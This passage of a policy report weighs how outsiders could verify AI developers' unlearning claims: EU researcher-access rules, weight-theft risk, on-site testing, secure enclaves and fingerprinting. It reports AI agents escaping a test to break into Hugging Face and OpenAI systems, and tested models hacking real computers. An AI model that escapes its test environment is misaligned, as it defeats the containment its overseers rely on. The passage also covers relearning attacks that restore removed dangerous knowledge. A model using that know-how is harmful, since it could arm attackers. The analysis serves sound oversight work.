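If the regulator had approved the application, it would have sent TikTok a reasoned request with start and end dates for access. The regulator also decides whether the platform sends researchers a copy of the data or they must work in a secure processing environment, a controlled system from which they cannot remove the data. Whoever operates that system must log its use and provide enough computing power for the project. The platform may not restrict standard analytical tools unless the request allows it, and it must supply the documentation researchers need to understand the data.

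A platform can ask the coordinator to amend a request but can't simply refuse it. It can ask for an amendment only if it doesn't have the data or if access would cause significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets, and it must propose another way to meet the researchers' needs. The coordinator judges a security or secrecy objection by how well the platform has substantiated it, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the planned safeguards would reduce that harm. According to the preamble to the delegated act, commercial considerations are a reason to change the means of access rather than to refuse it automatically.

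A platform that loses can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator does not have to take part, and its decision stands if the two sides fail to agree. The time limits in Article 40 and the delegated act are:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days |
| The platform asks for an amendment | 15 days |
| The coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days |
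| The platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Mediation begins | 20 working days after the platform asks |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days after it begins |

A dispute in which every step took the maximum time would last about 33 weeks. It could take longer, because the coordinator can extend the first deadline by giving reasons and a new date, and either side can go to court. The law firm Matheson notes that a platform in Ireland may have to appeal quickly after the reasoned request if it believes the researcher isn't entitled to any data.

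### The first year of applications

Researchers' right to request platform data was supposed to apply from 17 February 2024. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, filed a request that day about chatbots and the coming European elections, but the rules that made such requests workable arrived 20 months later, well after the vote. In the first week of those rules, AlgorithmWatch applied again for data, now on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that it wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many only read the summary.

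Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms. In her keynote on 16 September, nearly eleven months after the portal opened, Weller reported that coordinators had not approved any. The ordinary limit of 80 working days had run out by then for all 49, so coordinators must have refused each application, extended its deadline or missed it. There is no published count of refusals. Weller said that coordinators go through several rounds of questions with researchers before they consider approval, and that Ireland's coordinator is responsible for the vast majority of platforms.

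*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) states that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate Google. This is probably a mistake, because AlgorithmWatch's own account mentions only an application, and Weller's statement came twelve days after the article.

Without approvals, there were also no amendment disputes to learn from, because a platform can ask for an amendment only after it receives a reasoned request. Nobody yet knows how strictly a coordinator will examine a claim about security or trade secrets, and developers would make such claims about weights.

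Applicants also have trouble finding out what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these underdeveloped and highly superficial. Neither Article 40 nor the delegated act defines "data". According to a summary of Annabell's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026), platforms exploit this by interpreting the word as aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets.

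### Enforcement over public data

The Commission has done more to enforce access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On and What to Expect* reports that researcher access was one of three breaches, alongside X's deceptive blue checkmark and its opaque advertising archive. The Commission objected, among other things, that X's terms of service barred researchers from collecting public data from the site themselves. The decision did not concern vetted researchers, so it sets no precedent for how the Commission would treat a platform that withheld internal data.

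The Commission has opened several other proceedings over researchers' access to public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too difficult. It closed the data-access part of its case against AliExpress by accepting binding commitments, which Peers compares to a settlement.

The maximum fine under the DSA is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, twice the AI Act's ceiling for refusing access to a model. The Commission can also impose heavy daily fines on a platform that ignores a finding against it. The AI Act's rules on daily penalties are vague, so a developer that kept refusing access would face less pressure than a platform.

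### What could a researcher request from OpenAI?

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). If a researcher applied in early January, the coordinator could take until late April to decide. The Act already covers Google's AI Overviews because Google Search is a designated search engine.

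The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect researchers to ask how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, and whether OpenAI's measures against systemic risks are adequate. It is not yet settled whether researchers can also study conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

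Some of this data could help check a robustness claim about the deployed product. The delegated act's examples of data researchers may request include records of content moderation systems and results from pre-launch tests of new features. A researcher might therefore ask how often ChatGPT's filters blocked a certain kind of request before and after OpenAI changed them. The coordinator would first have to accept that the filters are part of the service it oversees.

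A request for the weights would probably fail. The delegated act does not mention them, although it does say that the kinds of data researchers can request may evolve. A researcher could argue that weights are stored numbers and therefore data. OpenAI could reply that the act's examples are all records about users, content and systems, while weights are the system itself. Even if the researcher won that argument, they would still need permission to fine-tune the model, and a right of "access to data" does not clearly include a right to alter it.

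OpenAI could challenge the designation in court, but other companies have gained little by doing so. Amazon and Zalando lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed. Amazon briefly won a delay in publishing information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned it.

### Which parts would work for AI models?

The main weakness of voluntary access is that developers choose their own testers, and approval by an outside authority would remove that power. Researchers could choose both the model and the question, and would not depend on the developer to invite them back. They also would not need to persuade the Commission to open an evaluation, which matters for claims about less prominent models that a small AI Office may never examine.

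The limits on when platforms can refuse access would also suit model weights. If a developer objected that a university could not protect its model from theft, rules like those for platforms would require the developer to explain the danger and offer an alternative that still allows the research. An API that only returned the model's answers would not be enough for a relearning test, but fine-tuning on the developer's own servers would be, so the authority could accept the security objection and still have the test done.

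The DSA's deadlines would help less unless they were tighter. The DSA lets the coordinator postpone its decision and sets no maximum delay. The first year suggests that delay by the authority can obstruct research as seriously as resistance from the company. An eight-month delay would be worse for AI than for most platform research, because the developer might have replaced the model by then. The DSA grants vetted status for a single project. An authority could save time by vetting research teams in advance, so that each new application concerned only the model and the test.

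The eligibility rules would also need to change. Apollo Research evaluates models for AI companies, so a developer could argue that it has commercial interests in the result. A university team could more easily show that it is independent of commercial interests, but it might never have fine-tuned a frontier model. The DSA's criteria cover researchers' ability to protect the data but not their ability to run a difficult experiment. That is reasonable for platform data but risky for a relearning test, where a badly chosen training text can hide a failure of unlearning.

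*Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that researchers outside the EU can apply for data access under the DSA if they study risks within the EU. The same rule for AI models would greatly increase the number of qualified testers. It could also make coordinators more cautious, because the delegated act already lists risks to the EU's security as a possible reason for delay.

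### How weights differ from platform data

A coordinator can reduce the risk of a data request by limiting the data provided. For example, TikTok could provide three months of posts from one country, without users' names. But a project that tests model weights needs access to the whole model, because a researcher with a tenth of the weights would have nothing to test.

Leaked personal data can do lasting harm that, as with leaked weights, nobody can fully undo. But a leaked sample of posts covers only some users and becomes less useful with time, while leaked weights would give the thief everything the model can do. The risk of theft also grows with the number of researchers who hold copies of the same model. If all 49 applications in May had been for copies of one company's model, approving them would have created 49 new places from which to steal it. Giving researchers different samples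 of platform data does not multiply the risk to a single asset in this way. An AI version of the law would therefore have to make controlled access the default for dangerous models, whereas under the DSA the coordinator decides case by case whether a secure environment is necessary.

Testing also costs much more. Many social scientists can analyse a dataset on a university's computers, but hundreds of fine-tuning runs on a frontier model need specialised hardware that few universities have. The DSA's rule on computing power is a useful start, but it applies only when the coordinator requires a secure environment. The operator must then provide enough computing power, but the rule does not settle who pays. Most researchers could not use the right at all if they had to pay for tests on a frontier model, while developers who had to pay without limit could reasonably complain about speculative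 requests. A law could set a fixed allowance for each approved project and charge it to the developer whose claim is under test.

The duty to publish could also help attackers. A relearning study that followed normal academic practice would describe the training text and settings that restored the dangerous knowledge, which is what an attacker needs. Goanta and Iamnitchi address a milder version of this problem with sensitive platform data, and suggest that such research may need new forms of peer review and publication, since outsiders cannot check findings based on data that nobody may share. For weights, the authority could let a second approved team repeat the test before the first publishes a shortened account.

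### Proposals for a researcher route

Researchers proposed wider access to AI models before the EU's platform rules took effect. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers and found that insufficient access often limited their work, though their needs varied greatly by research topic. They recommended research APIs that would give each project only the access it needs. Such an API could support a relearning test if it allowed fine-tuning, but developers would still decide whether to build it.

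Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, criticised developer-run access programmes for lacking independence from the companies' interests. They asked developers to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test products in good faith, and suggested that outside bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies. Their proposal is closer to the DSA's public-data route, since it protects tests of a product that anyone can use. It would make jailbreak studies safer for researchers but would not give them access to the weights.

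Neither proposal would bind developers, and the EU's code of practice dropped its aim of wider white-box access before it was finalized. The EU would probably have to amend the AI Act or pass another law to give researchers a binding right of access.

Industry would almost certainly oppose such a right. The software association BSA objected to weight access even for the Commission. Platforms similarly argued against Article 40 that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it negligently. Weller answered that the same platforms regularly sell this data. That reply would not work against a developer of closed models, because it doesn't give its weights to customers either.

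A narrower right would partly answer the objection. Researchers could test deployed products under a safe harbour without special approval, and apply for permission to fine-tune only when a developer had made an unlearning claim that queries cannot check. This would keep the number of sensitive projects small and give the authority a clear way to judge whether access is necessary. But it might also discourage developers from making precise claims, since vague ones would expose them to fewer requests. To prevent that, the right would have to cover any removal of knowledge that a developer relies on in its safety case, even if it has not announced the removal publicly.

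## Can weights be tested without exposing them to theft?

Any thorough test of an unlearning claim, whether required by law or done by agreement, gives more people access to the weights. Developers object that one of those people, or a hacker who exploits their access, could steal a copy.

RAND, an American research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why stealing a model's weights would do so much damage. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Someone who stole the weights would avoid that cost and could run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The developer could not filter or monitor the stolen copy's use, ban its users or recall it.

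According to RAND, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In the other case, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a model that Mistral had shared with the company. Both leaks began with a copy held by a trusted outsider, and a verifier with a copy would be in the same position.

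Each extra copy of the weights also raises the risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that every site holding them has a 1 per cent chance of a theft each year. The overall risk is 1 per cent if only the developer holds the weights, but almost 6 per cent if a regulator, a safety institute and three universities also hold copies. Universities are probably easier to break into than an AI company. A regulator that collected the weights of five developers would also be a far more attractive target than any one of them, because a single break-in would yield all five models.

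### How well do developers protect weights now?

The added risk depends on how secure the verifier is compared with the developer. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its report, which defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The report includes 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's security firm.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
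|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Developers don't publish enough to confirm this. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to set a security goal that covers insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is roughly level 3. Anthropic had a similar aim for the protections it introduced in May 2025, and did not promise that they would stop the most capable states. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the SL5 Task Force, a group still trying to turn level 5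 into a standard companies could adopt.

Weights are not perfectly safe even on a developer's own premises. In summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, they also breached OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A fair assessment would compare the risk that a test adds with the risk the weights already face.

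### Leaks through contractors and evaluators

Several incidents in 2026 show how outsiders can add to that risk. In April, members of a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its release to a limited group of companies. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that they guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

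This is a worrying precedent for outside evaluation, but the group used the model without taking its weights. Anthropic found no sign that the activity had reached its own systems. A developer can cancel a credential once it discovers the misuse, but it can do nothing about a stolen copy. Anthropic had also given about 40 companies access. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought thousands of people at those companies could probably use the model, which made a leak almost inevitable. A team of six verifiers would add very little to that number.

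Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, had a breach closer to weight theft. In early October, hackers used internal credentials to enter customer accounts. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that wanted money. Later that month, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines by breaking into the outside cloud provider that hosted them. A verifier that rents computers could have the same problem, since its security would depend on a cloud provider that the developer didn't choose.

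Irregular, which tests AI models for hacking ability, caused a different kind of accident by leaving test machines connected to the internet while telling the models that they had no access. The models then compromised real computer systems. They included models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). Google later disclosed that it was affected too (Constantin, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, 2026). Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the firm had not configured its isolation controls and that it corrected this the same day (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026).

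Lahav also co-wrote RAND's report on protecting weights, so even experts can make basic mistakes. No weights leaked, but one evaluator's error affected four developers. A verifier that held all four companies' weights could make an equally simple error with much worse results.

None of these incidents involved a public body. They support keeping the number of sites and people small, but they do not show that a regulator would be worse at protecting weights than a private contractor.

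### Five places to run the test

A verifier could work on the developer's premises, send jobs to the developer's machines, use a secure enclave, or take the weights to a neutral facility or a government computer centre.

| Arrangement | Who could copy the weights | Who could read the test questions | Can a relearning test run there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | The developer, and visitors if controls fail | The verifier, and the developer unless it is kept from looking | Yes |
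| Remote jobs | The developer, and the verifier if controls fail | The verifier and the developer | Yes, if the interface accepts any training code |
| Secure enclave | Only the developer, if the enclave works | Only the verifier, if the enclave works | In principle |
| Neutral facility | The developer and the facility's operator | The verifier and the operator | Yes, with enough hardware |
| State-held copy | The developer and the state | The state | Yes, with enough hardware |

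### On the developer's premises

Casper and colleagues propose giving auditors unrestricted white-box access in a secure room at the developer's site. They compare this to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities in person.

A tester in such a room does not need to copy the weights. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require unrestricted read access to the whole weight file, so a developer can put a copy-resistant interface around it. For a relearning test, the interface would let the tester train, rescale and query the model but would have no export command.

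Limiting outgoing data also makes frontier models slow to steal because they are so large. A model with three trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about three terabytes. A thief would need about 35 days to copy it through a connection limited to one megabyte per second. Exam scores and written answers take up only a few megabytes, so a strict limit would hardly inconvenience the verifier. Anthropic included limits on outgoing data in its May 2025 protections for this purpose.

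Testing on the developer's premises already works at frontier scale, because the developer's staff fine-tune the same models on the same machines. The verifier has to travel and give up some flexibility, and the developer's security staff have to set up accounts and supervise visitors. Hundreds of fine-tuning runs can continue overnight unattended, so the testers mainly need to be there to design the attacks and read the results.

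Visitors could still learn trade secrets. In a later report, RAND explains that companies can keep weights on secured servers but find it harder to contain "algorithmic insights", the methods that make training work. These can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry such knowledge between them. They suggest escorts, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and rooms where evaluators read sensitive documents on site.

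Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies regularly recruit researchers from competitors, so employees may spread more inside knowledge than auditors do. Financial auditors also see valuable secrets, and they work under confidentiality clauses, set terms of engagement and, in the United States, legal rules against conflicts of interest. Similar rules could probably reduce the risk from verifiers to about the level developers already accept from their staff.

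On-site testing is less independent because the developer owns the machines. An administrator could read the exam questions from the machines' memory even if the verifier had encrypted the file. The Commission can order logging switched off so that the questions aren't recorded, but an administrator could still read them. The verifier also has to trust that the machine has loaded the right model.

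### Remote jobs on the developer's machines

A verifier can avoid travel by sending code through an interface. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which the verifier first receives a complete mock model to experiment with. Once the code works, the verifier submits it, and the developer's machines run it on the real weights and return the results. This is probably the fastest way to repeat a test, because a verifier in another country can start a new run as soon as it has read the last results.

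Some test results that look harmless can reveal the weights. Casper and colleagues note that a tester could reconstruct the weights from the results of multiplying them by the activations that feed into them, while sharing a small subset of the weights themselves would probably be safe. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason to inspect what leaves its machines, but it could abuse these inspections to block a test that might embarrass it. They propose a process in which the developer can object to a request and someone else settles the dispute.

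A relearning test needs few outputs that could be used to steal weights. The verifier needs scores, written answers and perhaps a graph of how fast the model learned. Its code may use gradients or activations during the attack, but the verifier doesn't need to export them. The interface can therefore restrict outputs tightly without restricting the training code.

In 2024, Casper and colleagues considered it an open research problem to design such an interface to be comprehensive, flexible and secure at once. An ordinary commercial fine-tuning service is much narrower, and it would show the developer all the training data. As with on-site testing, the developer could also read the questions or run the job on another model.

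### In a secure enclave

A secure enclave could remove both of these weaknesses. This hardware encrypts everything in its memory so the machine's operator cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a report, called an attestation, on the software it has loaded. The developer and the verifier both check the report. If it matches the software they agreed on, the developer sends in encrypted weights and the verifier sends in encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.

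In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe was the first use of this method to protect both a developer's proprietary frontier-class weights and another organisation's private test. The model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor in Google's cloud. The questions, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, kept by the AI benchmark developer MLCommons. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions, and its staff decrypted and marked the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions.

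Code can leak secrets too, so the steps involved more than uploading two files. In the general procedure, each side sees the other's code and must approve it before anything runs. Either side can black out parts that contain trade secrets, provided the software confirms that the hidden parts only call functions from an approved list. The list can include ordinary mathematical operations but not functions that send data over a network.

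The Gemini test fell short of this. Removing Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted a set-up it could not fully inspect. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud operator and the chip maker conspire, but here the operator was also the model's developer, so AVERI still had to trust the company it wanted to hide the questions from. An independent cloud and an independent attestation service would make the result more convincing.

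The pilot was nevertheless a large advance on an earlier trial. In 2024, Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined ran an enclave trial that took less than two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). Trask and colleagues say it used five rows of biology questions and GPT-2, an old model whose weights were already public. The trial showed that the procedure worked, but it involved no valuable weights that needed protection.

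*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a small Llama model in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The table compares this with the cost on ordinary machines.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, same number of cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics processor | 202 | $0.12 |

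The enclave itself slowed the model by only about a tenth, but it roughly doubled the cost because it required a larger rented machine. Most of the gap with the graphics processor came from the type of chip, since that kind of enclave could not use a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave with a suitable graphics processor to reduce the overhead to as little as a factor of five.

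Trask and colleagues used such a processor and put the overhead at under 5 per cent, but they took that figure from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which makes the chip, and did not report their own measurement. They found that the main bottleneck was human work on legal agreements and code review. Charnock and colleagues add that enclave tests have required all parties to be online at the same time, which would be awkward for a relearning test that runs for weeks.

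Commercial services suggest enclaves are becoming practical for running models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a technical design from Anthropic and a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave.

Relearning tests are harder because the enclave has to train the model as well as run it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that enclaves could in principle protect a model at every stage, including training, but that running a finished model is the easier use. Neither the 2024 trial nor the Gemini pilot involved training.

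Model size is the other obstacle. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just storing a three-terabyte model would take 38 H100s, and fine-tuning usually needs considerably more memory. Trask and colleagues name large clusters of linked enclaves as their next goal. For now, enclaves are a promising way to hide test questions from the developer of a smaller model, but nobody has shown that they can host a full relearning test at frontier scale.

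Enclaves also have security flaws. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that exploit side effects of a chip's operation, such as timing, or cause it to misidentify where data sits in memory. They note that running an audit on several makers' hardware makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, since breaking one enclave is enough to leak them. For the most dangerous models, an enclave would be safest inside the developer's existing security perimeter, where a flaw in the chip would not immediately expose the weights to outsiders.

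### A neutral facility or a state-held copy

If the weights move to a neutral facility, the developer can no longer watch the test or slow it down. An operator that works for neither side can keep the machines available and the old versions unchanged. The facility could make itself less attractive to thieves by accepting one model at a time and erasing each one after its test. It would then hold one developer's weights for perhaps two months instead of keeping a permanent collection.

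The facility would need security at least as good as the developer's and enough specialised hardware to run frontier models, though the hardware might stand idle between tests. Gemini could not easily run without Google's own software, so a neutral operator would probably receive proprietary code as well as weights. The developer's engineers would have to adapt both to unfamiliar machines, which could take up much of the time allowed for the test.

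Keeping a copy of the weights on a government's own computers gives the verifier the most freedom. Officials could repeat a test years later, try new attacks as they are discovered, and keep every test question secret from the developer. But the government would have to protect the copy for as long as it kept it. The copy would be a target for other states, and the government's own intelligence or military agencies might want to use it for something other than testing. A rule against such use would help, but the developer would have no technical way to enforce it.

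### Are the tested weights the deployed weights?

A developer that expects a bad result could give the verifier a safer model than the one it sells. In 2015 regulators discovered that Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Substituting a model would deceive testers in much the same way.

The usual protection is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The verifier records the fingerprint of the weights it tests. If the deployed file has the same fingerprint, its weights are identical to those tested.

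The verifier still has to establish which file the developer's servers are using. Schnabl and colleagues solve this with attestation. During the audit, the enclave calculates the model's fingerprint and signs a statement that links the fingerprint to the test code, the questions and the score. The statement goes into a public log. The developer later serves the model to customers from another enclave, which recalculates the fingerprint and does not run the model if the fingerprint has changed. Customers can then check that their answers come from the audited model.

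This only works if the developer serves the model from enclaves. Otherwise, inspectors could pick servers at random, calculate the fingerprint of the weights on each, and compare the servers' answers with those of the tested model. Comparing output probabilities would be more precise, although these vary slightly with the hardware. A developer could still cheat, but would risk being caught.

Exact fingerprints are also inconvenient when developers change their models for harmless reasons. Companies often store weights at lower precision to save memory, which changes the fingerprint and can change the model's behaviour. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their Llama model to fit it into the enclave, and the compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a general exam, compared with 58.9 for the fuller version. Their system can certify that one file is a compressed version of another, but not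 that the two behave alike. For a relearning test, the verifier should use the deployed version or repeat a few attacks on it.

A fingerprint of the weights does not cover the filters around them. To check a robustness claim about a whole product, the verifier also needs fingerprints of the classifiers, their thresholds and the system prompt. Even then, a small update the next day would make the match out of date.

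The version from before unlearning is even harder to authenticate, because it was never deployed. A developer could supply a weak model and claim it was the original, which would make the unlearning look less necessary and the amount recovered harder to interpret. If developers had to register a fingerprint of each important checkpoint when they saved it, they could not pass off another model as the original after a dispute began. Registration would take little effort and reveal nothing about the weights.

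With a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given answer, without revealing the weights or relying on trusted hardware. Schnabl and colleagues describe this method as orders of magnitude slower than their approach. Since a relearning test involves hundreds of training runs, such proofs are not realistic for frontier models today.

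### What does the test leave behind?

A successful relearning test creates a model more dangerous than the one the developer released. In the invented virology case, the verifier would end up with the retrained weights, a set of dangerous answers, and a record of which text and settings restored the model's knowledge. The record may be the easiest to steal, since it could fit in an email.

Many fine-tuning methods save their changes in a small separate file rather than in another full copy of the model. The file is useless without the original weights, but it could get past a limit on outgoing data that would stop the full model. If the original weights leaked later, a thief who had the file would not need to repeat the relearning. The interface should therefore block these files as strictly as it blocks the weights.

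An enclave makes deletion simpler because it creates a temporary encryption key when it starts and destroys the key when it stops, so anything left in memory becomes unreadable. Trask and colleagues extend this to data on disk by keeping the disk's keys only in the protected memory. On ordinary machines, the verifier can encrypt each relearned model with its own key and destroy the key at the end, which also makes forgotten backups useless. An administrator could still copy the model while it is running, but on the developer's machines this adds little danger because the developer's staff could restore the removed knowledge themselves.

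If the Commission moves towards a fine, the developer will want to challenge the test, and a verifier that had deleted everything might be unable to defend the result. The verifier should therefore keep the scores, fingerprints, random seeds and training text in encrypted storage but delete the relearned weights. A second team could recreate those weights, as long as the developer had kept the tested version.

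Testers can also limit how much dangerous material they produce. A computer can mark multiple-choice exams without anyone reading the answers. But when Qi and colleagues tested TAR, longer answers revealed knowledge that the exam had missed, so someone should read a sample. A few security-cleared specialists could do this in the secure room. Training on harmless text is also safer and sometimes restores a good deal of knowledge, but a failure to restore it this way is weaker evidence of unlearning than a failure with dangerous text.

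Tests of hacking ability need stronger isolation, because a model that can act may do damage during the test. The Irregular case suggests a simple precaution of trying to reach the internet from the test machine before loading the model. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) listed tighter network controls, confined execution, automated security tests and better monitoring among its changes. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could shut down automatically if a model tampered with its surroundings, since the fingerprints would no longer match. But the chip they describe takes fingerprints when software loads, so it might miss later changes.

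### Lessons from source-code inspection

Governments have inspected valuable commercial software for years without taking it away. The best-known case is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England, which opened in 2010 to examine the Chinese company's equipment for British telephone networks. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the centre's staff needed British security clearance. From 2014, a board chaired by a senior British cybersecurity official oversaw the centre's work, and outside auditors checked its independence from Huawei's headquarters.

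The centre found serious flaws in Huawei's software, so a company-funded site can still produce results the company dislikes. But in 2018 the oversight board reported that the centre could not confirm that the source code it had inspected matched the software running in British networks, because Huawei's process for turning source code into finished programs was too inconsistent for a reliable comparison. In 2019 the board still offered "only limited assurance" about the risks to national security.

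Matching what is tested to what is deployed is easier for weights than for source code, which has to go through a complicated build process before it runs. A verifier can test the same weights file that the developer deploys, and can use a single fingerprint to check that it is the same. The Huawei case shows why the matching problem should be settled before testing begins, particularly for the software around the model.

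Microsoft's Government Security Program is another precedent. Since 2003 it has let participating governments examine the source code of Windows and other products, including at supervised "transparency centres". Microsoft evidently considered this compatible with protecting its code. But it set up the programme voluntarily to reassure customers, and reading a program's code is less dangerous than restoring a model's knowledge of biological weapons. These precedents support supervised access to secrets in general, but they are less informative about the hazards of a relearning test.

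### Which objections defeat a copy, and which defeat any test?

Theft of model weights can't be undone, which is a strong reason not to give a verifier a copy of a dangerous model. Even a verifier with excellent lawyers and carefully vetted staff could lose the weights through a cloud provider. A regulator that kept several developers' models would also likely become a prime target. Few verifiers are likely to match the security of a leading AI company soon, and the advantages of having a copy over unrestricted fine-tuning on the developer's machines rarely justify the added risk. Handing over a copy is easier to justify if the weights are already public or the model is too weak to be dangerous.

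Neither argument rules out supervised testing where the weights are already stored. The outgoing connection can be kept too slow to copy the weights out, and testing adds only a few people to the many employees who already work with the model. Some risk remains from stolen credentials and malicious insiders, but the developer already has to manage both. If its security is so poor that a few supervised visitors could steal the weights, they are at risk even without outside testing.

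Trade secrets are a better objection to in-place testing than theft of the weights, because visitors can remember what they see. That risk justifies limiting testers to the machines and documents they need, and barring them from working for a competitor soon afterwards. But a relearning test reveals little about how the developer trained the model, so the risk does not justify refusing the test.

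A relearned model is hazardous wherever the test happens. For a few subjects, such as making pandemic viruses, the hazard could justify using a harmless proxy, letting only a small cleared team see the answers, or postponing the test until the machines are properly isolated.

Testing the weights on the developer's premises compromises the test's independence more than the weights' security. The developer controls the site and hardware, and may be able to see the questions or switch the model. Registered fingerprints and random checks make a switch less likely to succeed, and an enclave could eventually hide the questions. Until enclaves can handle frontier models, a verifier can bring new questions to each test and choose the attacks only after the developer has committed to a fingerprint. The developer might still learn the questions, but it would be too late to train the model on them.

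## Who should verify a claim, and what can the verdict say?

A relearning test on the developer's machines needs only a few people, so it matters a lot who they are. The candidates are regulators' staff, government safety institutes, audit firms, non-profit evaluators and academics, and each lacks something the work requires.

| Verifier | Skill | Independence | Security | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
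| Regulator's staff | Few specialists so far | No income from developers, but exposed to political pressure | Government clearance and systems | Can compel access in the EU |
| Safety institute | Strong, including work on unreleased models | No income from developers, but relies on their goodwill | Government clearance and systems | Tests by agreement |
| Paid auditor | Strong on procedure, often weaker on models | The developer usually chooses and pays | Depends on the firm and its contract | Tests under contract |
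| Non-profit evaluator | Strong | No shareholders, but donors and staff may have ties to AI companies | Varies a good deal | Tests by agreement |
| Academic | Strong on methods, but few have fine-tuned a frontier model | Usually no commercial stake | Usually the weakest | No right to test models |

Regulators have the best legal position, but public bodies are not always open about their work. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the US government has a secret framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the policy under freedom of information law and sued to get it. The government released 132 pages of records, but Marcus says they revealed only a small part of the framework.

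Safety institutes and non-profits have most of the relevant experience, but developers set the terms they work under. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, warns that Apollo Research, METR and the US government's CAISI lack the time and access for rigorous tests. Academics are in an even weaker position. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, points out that companies can restrict the accounts researchers need even to query a model.

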